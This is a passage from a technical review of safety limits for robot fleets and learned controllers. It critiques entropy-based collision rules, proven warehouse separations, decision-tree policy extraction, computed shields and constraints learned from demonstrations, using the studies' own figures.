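Simplifying the regions also removed η, a setting that matters. None of the four extracted rules uses it, and Narteni and colleagues suggest that it is not relevant for identifying safe runs with high probability. Their own figures are evidence against this. Restricting the rule "margin above 0.07 m" to values of η above 0.37 s reduces its reported false-safe rate from 8.6% to 1.8%. If η made no difference, the rate would still fall, but only to about 5.4%, because the rule would admit fewer runs. Robots that slow down earlier seem to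 collide less, and an operator reading only the extracted rules would not learn this.

### What persistent entropy measures

The 2025 study describes the fleet by its shape instead of its settings. It treats the robots' positions at one moment as points on the floor, with each robot starting as its own group. A distance threshold then rises from zero. When it reaches the gap between two groups, they merge and one group ends. A bar records how long each group lasted, so robots that are close together produce short bars and isolated robots produce long ones. Topologists call this method persistent homology. The full version also tracks holes, which the study leaves out.

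Persistent entropy condenses the bars into one number. Each bar's length, divided by the total length of all the bars, gives a share p, and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Toscano-Duran and colleagues give an example with five bars of lengths 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8. The total is 14, so the shares are 1/14, 1/14, 2/14, 2/14 and 8/14.

| Bars | Share of each | Contribution to the entropy |
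|---|---|---|
| Two of length 1 | 0.071 | 0.377 |
| Two of length 2 | 0.143 | 0.556 |
| One of length 8 | 0.571 | 0.320 |
| Total | | 1.25 |

Five bars of equal length would give the maximum entropy, ln 5, or about 1.61. The single long bar lowers the entropy, as would one robot far from a cluster of others.

The entropy depends only on each bar's share of the total length. Doubling every bar leaves it unchanged, so evenly spaced robots can have a high entropy whether the gaps between them are a centimetre or a metre. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of robots. It is about 3.0 for 20 robots but 2.64 for 14, which is below every collision threshold the study found. A fleet of 14 would therefore fail the rule even if its robots stood still at equal distances from one another.

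### The entropy rules and their errors

For collisions, the study reduced each of its two entropy-based regions to two conditions. The conditions are a mean or median entropy above 2.68 for the probabilistic region, and a mean above 2.66 or a median above 2.65 for the conformal region. The next table lists them with the other boundaries from both studies.

| Boundary | Input | Coverage | False-safe rate |
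|---|---|---|---|
| Skope-rules, 8 rules | settings | 92% | 27.5% |
| Logic Learning Machine, 35 rules (2024) | settings | 90% | 17% |
| Skope-rules, 20 rules (2025) | entropy | 87% | 19% |
| Probabilistic region (2024) | settings | 84% | 7% |
| Conformal region (2024) | settings | 85% | 10% |
| Probabilistic region (2025) | settings | 68% | 9.9% |
| Conformal region (2025) | settings | 69% | 10.1% |
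| Probabilistic region (2025) | entropy | 74% | 11.9% |
| Conformal region (2025) | entropy | 84% | 16.9% |
| Short rules from the probabilistic region | entropy | 69% | 9% |
| Short rules from the conformal region | entropy | 100% | 26% |

Toscano-Duran and colleagues write that entropy did better than the settings on every measure. Their regions had higher accuracy and coverage with entropy, but they also had a higher false-safe rate, about 12% and 17% against 10%. For a safety boundary, this is the rate that matters most. (All the regions can still satisfy their 10% guarantee, which limits a different probability.)

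The classifier based on the settings was also weaker in 2025 than in 2024. Using a different kind of curve and the same three settings, the earlier study reached a false-safe rate of 7% and a coverage of 84%. That false-safe rate is lower than the later entropy regions achieved, and the coverage is at least as high. The 35 rules of the Logic Learning Machine also had a lower false-safe rate and higher coverage than the 20 entropy rules, although 35 rules are harder to read.

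The comparisons do not use the same runs either. The accuracy figures imply that about 60% of the test runs for the entropy regions were free of collisions, compared with 55% for the settings regions in the same study. The 2025 figures for skope-rules with settings match those from 2024 to the last decimal, so they probably come from the earlier five-minute runs. Robots have less time to collide in a shorter run. To find out which input is better, one would have to fit both to one set of runs and test both on another.

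In the 2025 study, the settings regions also produced five short rules: η above 0.75 s, σ above 0.08 m, and relaxation time at most 0.25, 0.5 or 0.76 s. The study joins them by "or" and reports a coverage of 73% and a false-safe rate of 29%. These figures cannot be correct for the rules as printed. The 0.25 s and 0.5 s rules are redundant because any run that meets them also meets the 0.76 s rule. The other three exclude only runs with a low η, a low σ and a long relaxation time, which make up 14% of the sampled settings. The rules therefore admit 86% of all runs. Only about 55% are safe, so the rules must admit at least two-thirds of the runs with collisions. This check is possible only because the rules are readable, and it shows that someone should redo the count before using them.

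The pair of conditions at 2.68 describes finished runs quite well. But lowering the thresholds to 2.66 and 2.65 raises coverage from 69% to 100% and nearly triples the false-safe rate. Almost a third of the safe runs must therefore lie in an interval about 0.03 wide. An entropy of 2.68 corresponds to 14.6 bars of equal length, and 2.65 to 14.2. Small errors in the measured positions of real robots could easily move a run across such a threshold.

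It is also unclear whether low entropy precedes a collision or results from one. The mean covers the whole run, so if two robots collide after five seconds, the 195 seconds after the collision still count towards it. To find out, one would have to compare the entropy shortly before each collision with the entropy at similar moments in safe runs.

### The combined band

Runs with deadlocks tend to have high entropy. The study's short rule classifies a run as free of deadlocks if its mean or median entropy is at most 2.75. It covered 91% of the runs without deadlocks but also included 21% of the runs with deadlocks. Toscano-Duran and colleagues then combined the collision and deadlock rules. Under the combined rule, a run should avoid both collisions and deadlocks if its mean and median entropy lie between 2.68 and 2.75. With the thresholds from the conformal regions, the lower limits are 2.66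 and 2.65.

The study reports no coverage or false-safe rate for this band. The two edges also come from different experiments. The lower edge separates collisions from safe runs with margins of at most 10 cm, and the upper edge separates deadlocks from free movement with margins of up to 50 cm. The study does not show that 2.68 is still the right collision threshold in the wider range. The team could easily have tested this, because they had already labelled and plotted runs for both events.

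The error rates of the separate rules also do not apply to the band, because they are for "mean or median" and the band requires both. The band is also narrow, extending from 14.6 to 15.6 in terms of equal bars.

A simpler explanation for some of the pattern may be that large margins both keep robots apart, which raises the entropy, and cause deadlocks. If high entropy is mostly a sign of a large margin, an operator could limit the margin directly without using the topology. The study doesn't compare margin and topology for deadlocks.

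González Díaz, a co-author, is more cautious than the paper about what the approach has achieved. In a June 2025 talk, *Topology-based Optimization for Robot Fleet Behavior*, she said that the team does not claim definitive performance improvements over traditional methods, and stressed that the topological description is easier to interpret. The paper names autonomous driving, industrial automation and swarm robotics as fields that could benefit, but the evidence comes from one simulated crossing and one hand-written navigation program.

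### How the two kinds of rule differ

The same wording can describe a rule found after the runs or one set before them. "Margin above 7 cm" is a found rule for the 10,000 runs that produced it, but it would be a set rule for the next 1,000. The important differences are how the rule came about and what an operator can do with it. The three boundaries from the fleet studies differ on four points.

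| | Calculated margin | Rule learned from settings | Rule learned from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the quantity is known | Before the run | Before the run | After the complete run |
| What the operator can do | Set it | Set it | Only observe it |
| Range behind the rule | All settings that the formula covers | Margins up to 10 cm | Margins up to 10 cm for collisions, 50 cm for deadlocks |
| Candidates | One formula | 43 rules from two programs, plus four from the regions | 20 rules for collisions and 18 for deadlocks, plus short rules from the regions |

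Toscano-Duran and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy rules need the complete simulation. An operator also cannot set entropy directly, because it results from the movements of all 20 robots, which depend on the settings, the floor plan and chance. If a run has an entropy of 2.60, the operator cannot tell from the rule whether to change the margin, the relaxation time or the number of robots.

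The sampled range is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the rule. Researchers chose 10 cm as the largest margin, so the learned threshold had to be below 10 cm. This choice also affects the error rates, as the earlier discussion of sampling explained. The formula has limits too, since it assumes perfect perception and a known top speed. But a critic can see those assumptions in the derivation, whereas someone who reads "margin above 7 cm" would have to look up the experiment to find the sampled range.

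Narteni and colleagues also chose the rules they display from many candidates. They picked those with the highest coverage on the test data, so the coverage figures are probably a little too high. The false-safe rates should be less affected, since they were not used to choose the rules.

Researchers can also choose which quantity to measure after seeing the results. *Topological Data Analysis of Biological Aggregation Models* (2014), on flocks and swarms, notes that scientists designed many measures of collective motion "a posteriori", already knowing which behaviour they wanted to detect. Persistent entropy is better in this respect, because mathematicians defined it for other purposes years before the fleet experiments. Only the thresholds and the choice of summaries came from the collision data.

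Rules found after the runs have an advantage because the simulations include how the robots actually steer around one another. The formula assumes that two robots drive straight at each other and that neither reacts until the worst possible moment. The simulations suggest that much smaller margins prevent most collisions, which nobody could have worked out from the formula. An engineer could also use the same method for a machine that has no usable formula.

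### From a found rule to a fixed one

To rely on a found rule, an engineer has to turn it into a fixed one and test it again. This takes four steps.

1. **Link the outcome to settings.** The rule on margin and relaxation time has already passed this step. For entropy, an engineer would have to learn which settings keep the mean above 2.68, and Toscano-Duran and colleagues leave this to future work. The detour is only worthwhile if an entropy threshold carries over to new situations better than a threshold on settings does. Otherwise it is simpler to predict collisions from the settings directly.

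2. **Freeze the rule.** The engineer writes down the quantities, the thresholds, the conditions of use and the collision rate that would count as a failure, and changes none of them once the new runs have started.

3. **Run new simulations inside the permitted region.** By the 3/n limit, about 300 runs without a collision would show that the collision rate is probably below 1%. The rule "margin above 7 cm and relaxation time at most 0.79 s" would almost certainly fail this test, because at the rate implied by the original data, 300 runs would include about 23 with collisions. The obvious next experiment is to try margins between 10 and 33 cm, where neither the collision study nor the formula shows how much is enough.

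4. **Test the rule elsewhere.** The new conditions should include other floor plans, other numbers of robots, sensors that make mistakes, and finally real robots.

Some evidence suggests that the navigation program matters in the last step. *The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) used the same simulator to send ten robots along a corridor 5 m long and 3.5 m wide, with its ends joined so the robots could keep going. It compared three navigation methods in 200 runs each, using another topological measure. The robots' movements tended to settle into a stable pattern within 90 seconds with the pedestrian-like program from the fleet studies and with a second method, though at different speeds. They generally did not settle with the third, ORCA. These results suggest that a threshold on the shape of a fleet may need retesting whenever the program changes, although the runs did not measure how collisions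 depend on entropy.

*A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (2026) presents a way to optimize a topological summary that could otherwise only be observed. It treats the robots' positions at each of 30 moments as adjustable parameters, so a program can work backwards from a desired shape to the movements that produce it. The robots' task is to fill gaps in the coverage of 16 fixed sensors in a square grid. The task does not account for collisions, and all the robots start from the same point, so a planner for real machines would have to add a separation rule before using the method.

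### Starting from the hazards

A different approach is to decide what could go wrong before generating any data. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose five steps:

1. List everything that needs protection, including people, equipment and the environment, without ranking or leaving anything out.
2. List the ways in which each of these could come to harm, such as an arm within reach of a moving part.
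3. Turn each into a concrete chain of events, for example a blocked sensor that fails to detect a person.
4. Build a detailed simulation, inject the failure, and generate thousands of labelled variations.
5. Train models on this data to recognise and avoid the boundary of safe operation.

This order would have helped the fleet studies. An analyst who had first listed deadlocks as a hazard would have sampled large margins from the start, and both rules would have come from the same range. Odinokov and Yavorskiy illustrate harm that emerges from the group with warehouse robots that each behave correctly but still block one another.

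Their worked example, however, does not test whether its safety rule is adequate. A humanoid robot in a kindergarten has to place objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table, so that a can does not fall on a child who bumps into the table. The simulation varies the table, the weight of the can and the lighting, and labels a placement as safe if the can is more than 10 cm from the edge and as a violation if it is closer. A model trained on these labels can learn the 10 cm rule, which is useful when a camera has to find the edge of the table. But it cannot show whether 10 cm is enough, because the labels come from the rule and not from whether a can fell. This is the circular validation described in the previous section.

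Simulating the bump would fix this. If a child of a realistic weight runs into the table and the can falls from 12 cm, the data would show that the rule is wrong. Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiments, so their proposal describes how to collect evidence but does not show that the resulting boundaries are safe.

### A proven margin in a warehouse

In October 2026 the most complete comparison of margins came from a simulated warehouse. European standards require driverless trucks to have an emergency stop, and in practice one fallen object can halt an entire fleet. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing off only the affected area, called a dead zone. Robots whose route crosses it either drive in and stop there, or follow its edge anticlockwise and rejoin their route on the other side.

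A detour around the dead zone changes a robot's timing, so two robots whose original plans kept them apart could now meet. To prevent this, Ogorelysheva and colleagues calculate how far apart the original plans must keep the robots. The floor is a grid, and the ring around the dead zone contains P cells. They prove that a detour puts a robot at most P cells from where it would otherwise have been. If two robots both detour, the distance between them can shrink by at most 2P cells, so a planned separation of 2P + 1 cells keeps them out of the same cell. The researchers use a separate argument about arrival times to show that the robots cannot swap places either.

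A dead zone of one cell has a ring of eight cells around it, and the required separation is 17 cells. The proof assumes one rectangular dead zone of limited size, away from the walls, and robots that move one cell per time step and do not wait during a detour. It also requires a limit on how much a detour may change a robot's arrival time. A robot whose detour would exceed this limit drives into the dead zone instead.

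The team then simulated the rule on a 50-by-50-cell grid, along with two shorter separations for which they have no proof. The table shows roughly how many transport jobs a fleet of up to 15 robots finished in 1,000 time steps with a one-cell dead zone.

| Response to the dead zone | Required separation | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole fleet | None beyond normal planning | 50 |
| Affected robots drive in and stop | None beyond normal planning | 210 |
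| Affected robots go round, proven separation | 17 cells | 74 |
| Affected robots go round, shorter separation | 9 cells | 120 |
| Affected robots go round, shortest separation | 4 cells | 160 |

Each set-up had 30 runs. The proven separation produced no collisions in any set-up, as it should if the program follows the proof. The nine-cell separation produced none either. With a four-cell separation and up to 25 robots, one run (3%) had a collision.

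One collision shows that a separation of four cells is not always safe, but gives little information about how often accidents would happen. Seeing no collisions at nine cells is compatible with a true rate of almost 10% in any one set-up. Ogorelysheva and colleagues suggest that nine cells may be a useful middle ground and leave its safety as an open question. All three separations were rules the team set before the runs. This makes the test fair, but only the 17-cell separation came with a reason to expect it to pass.

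Like the 33 cm margin, the proven rule reduces the fleet's output by keeping robots far apart. Only five or six robots could work on the grid at once, however many were waiting at its edge. For a dead zone of three by three cells, the required separation rises to 33 cells, and the fleet finished only 38 jobs.

The table also shows an alternative to reducing the margin, which is to have robots drive into the zone and stop there. These robots never leave their planned routes outside the zone, so they cannot meet anyone unexpectedly and need no extra separation. This manoeuvre is safe by construction under the same model, and robots using it finished almost three times as many jobs as those using the proven detour. However, the fleet loses one or two robots each time until someone clears the zone. If a warehouse can accept that loss, changing the manoeuvre gains more than relaxing the margin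 would, and the proof still holds.

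## Simulation tests of learned controllers with readable rules

Nearly all the robots and cars in the last two sections followed hand-written programs. When the controller is a trained network, engineers can either copy its behaviour into a readable decision tree and use the tree instead, or keep the network and put readable limits on what it may do.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

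A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of questions, such as "Is the pole leaning to the right?", until it reaches a branch that ends in an action. Each question and each final action is a node. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains such a tree with a neural network as its teacher. VIPER uses the network's choice of action in each state and its Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each possible action. It works in rounds:

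1. Run the network on the task and record every state it visits, with the action it chose there.
2. Give each recorded state a weight, which is the value of the network's choice minus the value of the worst available action.
3. Draw a training set from the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree control the system. Record the states it reaches and the action the network would have chosen in each, add them to the data, and return to step 2.
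5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in validation.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited, and the first recordings contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

The weights make the tree accurate in the states where a mistake matters most. For example, when a cart is balancing an upright pole, a push to the left might earn 200 points and a push to the right 199, so the state's weight is the difference, 1. When the pole is tipping over, the correct push might earn 150 points and the wrong one 10, so the weight is 140. Without weights, the tree would use as many nodes for the harmless choice as for the critical one.

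Bastani and colleagues prove with a small example that counting all mistakes equally can favour the worse controller. The teacher walks left along a row of states and turns off at the end to collect a reward. A controller that always goes left copies the teacher at every step but the last and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end. Weighting the mistakes also keeps decision trees small. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, while an earlier method that counted all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

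| Task | Tree size | What the researchers verified |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps, in a simplified model of the motion |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 nodes | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How much the inputs can change at 5 random states before the action changes |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | Nothing |

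The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a clearly poor decision in one group of states and added a node at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Such a precise repair would be hard to make in a network's weights.

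The proof covers only the tree. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others. They also could not prove that the Atari tree never loses, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. In both versions of Pong, the tree worked from positions and speeds, not from the picture on the screen.

Some later methods do without the teacher and compute a tree for the best behaviour directly from a model of the system. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) cite several of these in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, including one published in 2025, and write that they often cannot handle large environments.

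### Should engineers extract a readable controller or train one?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She argues that a simple explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because the complicated model would then be unnecessary. She also rejects the belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, structured quantities. She wrote mainly about decisions on people, such as bail, but similar mismatches between explanation and model have appeared in robot studies. One short rule from the robot-fleet studies, for example, admitted a much larger share of the runs with collisions than the regions it approximated did.

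The first objection doesn't apply to VIPER because its tree replaces the network. When the two disagree, the controller takes the tree's action, so the tree can't give a false explanation of the controller's behavior. Bastani and colleagues say the network is still needed because trees are hard to train directly. On the pole task, an older method that trained a tree without a teacher reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER reached 200 with far fewer runs, even counting those used to train the network.

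Much of Rudin's argument still holds under this reply. A tree with one question and two answers controlled the pole perfectly, so the task never required an opaque model. The network served only to find the tree. The comparison was with a single method from 2005, so a better training method could remove the need for a teacher network.

Her case is weaker for complicated machines. The half-cheetah tree earned 4% less reward than the network it was copied from, and it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a reviewer to work through. A tree can also inherit the faults of the controller it copies. When Bastani and colleagues wanted the cart to settle at a fixed point, neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, and they had to train the tree on a controller based on control theory instead. For tasks with a few measured quantities, it makes sense to try a readable controller first. Where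 that fails, the remaining option is to leave the controller opaque and limit its actions.

### Computing a shield from a model

A shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. To compute one, engineers need a model that lists the system's states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. The model may leave out anything that does not affect safety. Rieder and colleagues follow the standard method, which gives every unsafe state a risk of 1 and works backwards from there:

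risk of an action = sum over next states of (probability of that state × risk of that state)

The risk of any other state is the risk of its least dangerous action. A program repeats the calculation, looking one step further ahead each time, until it reaches a chosen horizon or the risk values converge. The shield then permits every action with a risk of at most ε, a threshold the user sets.

In one of their test tasks, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles with holes in it. Each move has a 5% chance of slipping in a different direction, and the risk limit ε is 7.5%. Suppose every slip from a certain tile ends in a hole, and the target tile has a risk of 1%. The risk of the move is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, so the shield permits it. If the target tile's risk were 3%, the move's risk would be 7.9% and the shield would block it.

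With a threshold of zero and an unlimited horizon, every permitted action leads to states that still have a riskless action. Within the model, even a controller that chooses permitted actions at random can therefore never cause harm if it starts in such a state. A positive threshold guarantees much less than it seems to, because the calculation assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible after the action in question, while a real controller may take another permitted risk at the next step. If it took 20 independent risks of 5%, it would have a 64% chance of failing.

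When every action exceeds the threshold, the shield of Rieder and colleagues permits only the least risky one, although engineers can instead choose a fixed response such as braking.

### Why shields are hard to read

A computed shield is a lookup table of states and permitted actions. The largest in the study by Rieder and colleagues had 232,216 entries, none of which included a reason for permitting or blocking an action. Converting the table into a decision tree makes the shield easier to understand, but shields produce larger trees than controllers do because they have to specify every permitted action in each state instead of just one. With five actions, there are 31 possible sets containing at least one permitted action. Two neighbouring states may have the same best action but permit different alternatives, in which case a shield's tree has to separate them.

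Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three levels. They illustrate these levels with a vehicle at position 3, an obstacle at position 7, and an operator who wants to know why the vehicle may not keep its speed.

- The top tree sorts states into safe (all actions permitted), critical (some permitted), dangerous (none below the threshold) and unsafe (harm has occurred). This state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away.
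- A smaller tree for that group of states gives the permitted actions. Only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 m.
- An execution tree follows the blocked action to its consequences. At the same speed the vehicle would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 by 50 tiles, a simulated motorway and an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The table gives the sizes for the last two. In the motorway tasks, the shield has to keep a distance of 20 m from other vehicles.

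| Task | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top tree | Nodes in a second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiway, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiway, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

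The paper says its trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, which is true compared with the lookup tables. Compared with a single tree, the top tree is at most about 12 times smaller, and in the simplest task it is no smaller. The split helps an operator who asks about one situation, but an inspector approving the complete shield would have to read the top tree and every second-level tree. The number of second-level trees cannot be worked out from the averages.

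The small trees also depend on questions that people supplied, such as "How far is the nearest hole?". The study measures readability by counting nodes and leaves tests with human readers to future work. It does not compare collision rates, because explaining a shield does not change what the shield blocks.

### Fixed rules around trained drivers

Engineers can also make a shield readable from the start by writing it as a few rules. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2025) used such rules to shield two neural networks trained to drive on a simulated motorway. One had learned to drive fast without crashing, and the other was an adversary rewarded for collisions.

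Under the main rule, the enforcer replaces the network's action with braking if the gap to the vehicle ahead is no longer than the following distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model described earlier. A stricter version always assumes the car is at top speed and the vehicle ahead is stationary. Other rules speed the car up when the gap is much longer than necessary and move it to the right when the lane there is free. Each pair of crash and distance figures comes from 100 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds, half with one decision per second and half with two.

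| Road and rules | Ordinary driver: crashes | Ordinary driver: average distance | Adversary: crashes | Adversary: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, no rules | 0 | 1.0 km | 100 | 0.08 km |
| One lane, strict distance | 0 | 0.07 km | 0 | 1.3 km |
| One lane, RSS distance | 0 | 0.9 km | 0 | 1.5 km |
| One lane, RSS distance and speeding up | 0 | 1.4 km | 0 | 1.5 km |
| Three lanes, no rules | 10 | 2.0 km | 100 | 0.4 km |
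| Three lanes, RSS distance, speeding up and keeping right | 0 | 2.0 km | 1 | 2.0 km |

Without the enforcer there were 210 crashes in 400 runs, 200 of them from the adversary. With it there was one crash in 800 runs. For a network meant to drive well, the only evidence of fewer crashes is from the three-lane road, where they fell from 10 in 100 runs to none. By the 3/n limit, the true crash rate there with the rules is probably below 3%.

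The strict rule reduced the ordinary network's distance by more than 90% but let the adversary travel 1.3 km. After the enforcer braked, the vehicle ahead moved out of sensor range and the enforcer switched off. The ordinary network then slowed to a halt on the empty road, while the adversary accelerated. The distance lost to a boundary thus depends on the controller, and a test with one network may not predict the loss for another.

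In the three-lane runs, the enforcer changed nearly half of all actions, so the rules determined much of the driving. This also explains why the ordinary driver on one lane travelled further with the speeding-up rule than without any rules.

The single crash happened because the simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead. While the car was overtaking, the closest vehicle in its own lane was not among them until too late, and the network made only one decision per second. No crash occurred in 100 runs of the same kind with two decisions per second. A model checker had confirmed that the enforcer brakes whenever the measured gap is too short, but this could not protect against a vehicle missing from the simulator's report. A separate weakness is that the lane-change rule checks only for vehicles ahead, so it would permit a move into the path of a faster car coming from behind.

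Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the limit into the network. Their automated car drives third in a line of five, and simulated human drivers control the others. The network proposes an acceleration, and a final layer changes it as little as possible to satisfy a barrier function, the kind of limit described in the section on proofs:

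h = gap − 0.3 s × speed

The layer is active during training, so the network learns to work with its corrections. Similar conditions help protect the cars behind, but the program may relax them when they conflict with the automated car's own safety, so the safety of the human drivers is not guaranteed.

In one test, a car ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, and the network-controlled car hit the car in front only without the layer. A standard formula for human car-following also avoided the crash, so in this case the layer only made up for a weakness of the learned controller. In two other tests, a driver behind the automated car accelerated by mistake, and only networks with the layer prevented a collision. When the last car's driver made the mistake, the layer also needed a learned model of how the human drivers respond.

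Zhou and colleagues varied how hard and how long the car ahead braked, and found that the range of disturbances without a collision grew by almost 60% with the layer. Training also converged faster, but they do not report a collision rate over many runs or how much performance was lost. The limit is also lenient, requiring a gap of only 4.5 m at the platoon's normal speed of 15 m/s. RSS with the more cautious values from the earlier worked example would require about 28 m.

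### Rules learned from safe demonstrations

Engineers who have no formula for a safety limit can try to learn it from recordings of people or machines that already behave safely, but these recordings contain no violations. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses a kind of decision tree that needs only safe examples. The tree finds a quantity whose recorded values form clear clusters, divides its range into intervals around those clusters, and repeats this within each interval. This produces a set of boxes around the demonstrations, and anything outside them counts as a violation.

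They trained a new controller that was penalized for each violation, rather than using the boxes as a shield, so nothing prevents it from breaking a rule later. After training, they removed the rules that the controller had hardly ever broken, reasoning that a real constraint forbids something that would have increased its reward. This makes the formula shorter, but it could also remove a limit that matters only in rare emergencies.

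Their first tests used two simulated robots that had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The learned rules gave roughly the same reward and number of violations as training with the true constraints, but they transferred poorly between tasks. When the simpler robot was trained to reach a goal with rules learned from that task, it earned a reward of 13.9 and a violation cost of 27.9. With rules learned from box-pushing, its cost fell to 4.5, but its reward fell to 0.5, so it barely performed the task. Rules from the goal task raised the violation cost of box-pushing from 26.2 to 54.5.

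Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of traffic on German motorways. Controllers trained with these rules collided and left the road less often than controllers trained without them, and earned more reward. The paper shows the rates only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

Because the rules are readable, anyone can check them against common sense. One requires a speed between 20.67 and 47.47 m/s (74 and 171 km/h), so a car that slowed down for a traffic jam would break it. Another requires a gap of 18.83 m to the vehicle ahead. A car at 30 m/s covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, and it is less than half the shorter of the two RSS gaps calculated earlier. A third pushes the car towards the left lane, and Baert and colleagues themselves call it debatable. Like the braking limits taken from traffic footage, these rules reflect what the recorded drivers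 did.

Baert and colleagues also appeal to a theoretical result about convex safe sets, which have no dents or gaps. A set made of several boxes is usually not convex, so the result does not guarantee that the controllers are safe.

Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, used demonstrations to override a controller. They fitted a decision tree to 15,000 steps of a trained expert and turned its branches into rules of the form "in this kind of state, take this action". In the pole task, a controller that acted at random scored 8 to 95 points per episode on its own. With the complete set of rules, it matched the expert in some episodes but scored as low as 167 points in others.

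The complete set prescribes an action in every state, so the random controller underneath did not affect the result. The experiment mainly tested how well the tree copied the expert. Müller and colleagues also tried a smaller set of rules that applied to at least 0.5% of states and matched the expert's action at least 95% of the time. This left some decisions to the controller, and the results were similar. But these rules still prescribe the expert's choice, even where a different action would be equally safe. As the researchers trained a new controller, it kept breaking many of the complete set's rules, probably because it had found another good way to balance the pole.

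### Collisions that a shield does not prevent

In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) started with safe recordings of people steering robots by remote control. They distorted each recording to create artificial violations, for example by making the robot drive faster or pass closer to people. A search program then looked for a formula that accepted the originals and rejected the distorted copies. It found 17 conditions that must always hold. One is "clearance at least 0.48 m", and another requires at least 0.42 seconds to a collision with a pedestrian.

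The shield uses the formula to check each possible action five steps ahead. If the controller's chosen action would break a condition and a person is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the largest margin. The team tested two trained navigation controllers among simulated moving people, running the same 1,839 episodes with and without the shield. The last column is calculated by subtracting the successes and collisions from the total.

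| Controller | Shield | Reached the goal | Ended in a collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, trained by trial and error | Off | 58.7% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| PointNav, trained by trial and error | On | 57.6% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| Small network trained to copy demonstrations | Off | 32.1% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Small network trained to copy demonstrations | On | 32.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |

About a fifth of PointNav's episodes seem to have changed from a collision to some other failure, so the robot avoided the person but still did not arrive. This is better for the pedestrian. The paper stresses that the success rate hardly changed, but that rate can stay stable even when the robot's behavior changes a lot.

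The shield stopped most of the collisions that a robot could prevent by itself. Nukapotula and colleagues call a contact avoidable if the robot was moving forward and the person was in front of it, so that stopping would have helped. For PointNav, the shield removed 82% of these contacts. If it left the other contacts unchanged, the overall rates give an estimate that avoidable contacts fell from about 24% of episodes to 4%, while the others stayed at about 14%. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining collisions would then involve a person who came from the side or from behind, or a robot that was not driving forward. This fits how the shield works. Like RSS, it can only choose among the robot's own actions, and stopping does not help when someone walks into the robot.

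On recordings from runs without the shield, the mined formula also missed many contacts, with a false-safe rate of 48% and a coverage of 78%. A simpler boundary, set from the range of values in the demonstrations, caught every contact but had a coverage of only 43%. The shield may do better than its false-safe rate suggests because it rechecks the situation at every step as a person approaches.

In a driving simulator, the team used rules mined from driving logs to shield a car controlled by a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. Collisions fell from 14 to 4, and the overall driving score rose slightly, from 63.0 to 65.6.

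The team also used the pedestrian rules to check the routes of a simulated delivery robot in a factory. The robot had to plan a new route whenever its current one broke a condition. With 10 pedestrians it kept about a metre of clearance and had no collisions, but with 50 it had about 2.5 collisions per run. In a separate set of five missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot collided once, when a dense group left it no permitted route that it could find in time.

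## Tests on industrial arms and robot swarms

Nearly all the evidence so far on learned boundaries and shielded controllers comes from simulators, where a wheel slips or a message arrives late only if a programmer has included that fault. Some of the newest work on arms and swarms has also been tested only in simulation. Hardware trials have mostly tested limits fixed in advance, and in several cases the machine's behavior or the measurements contradicted the limit.

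### Collision rules for a factory arm

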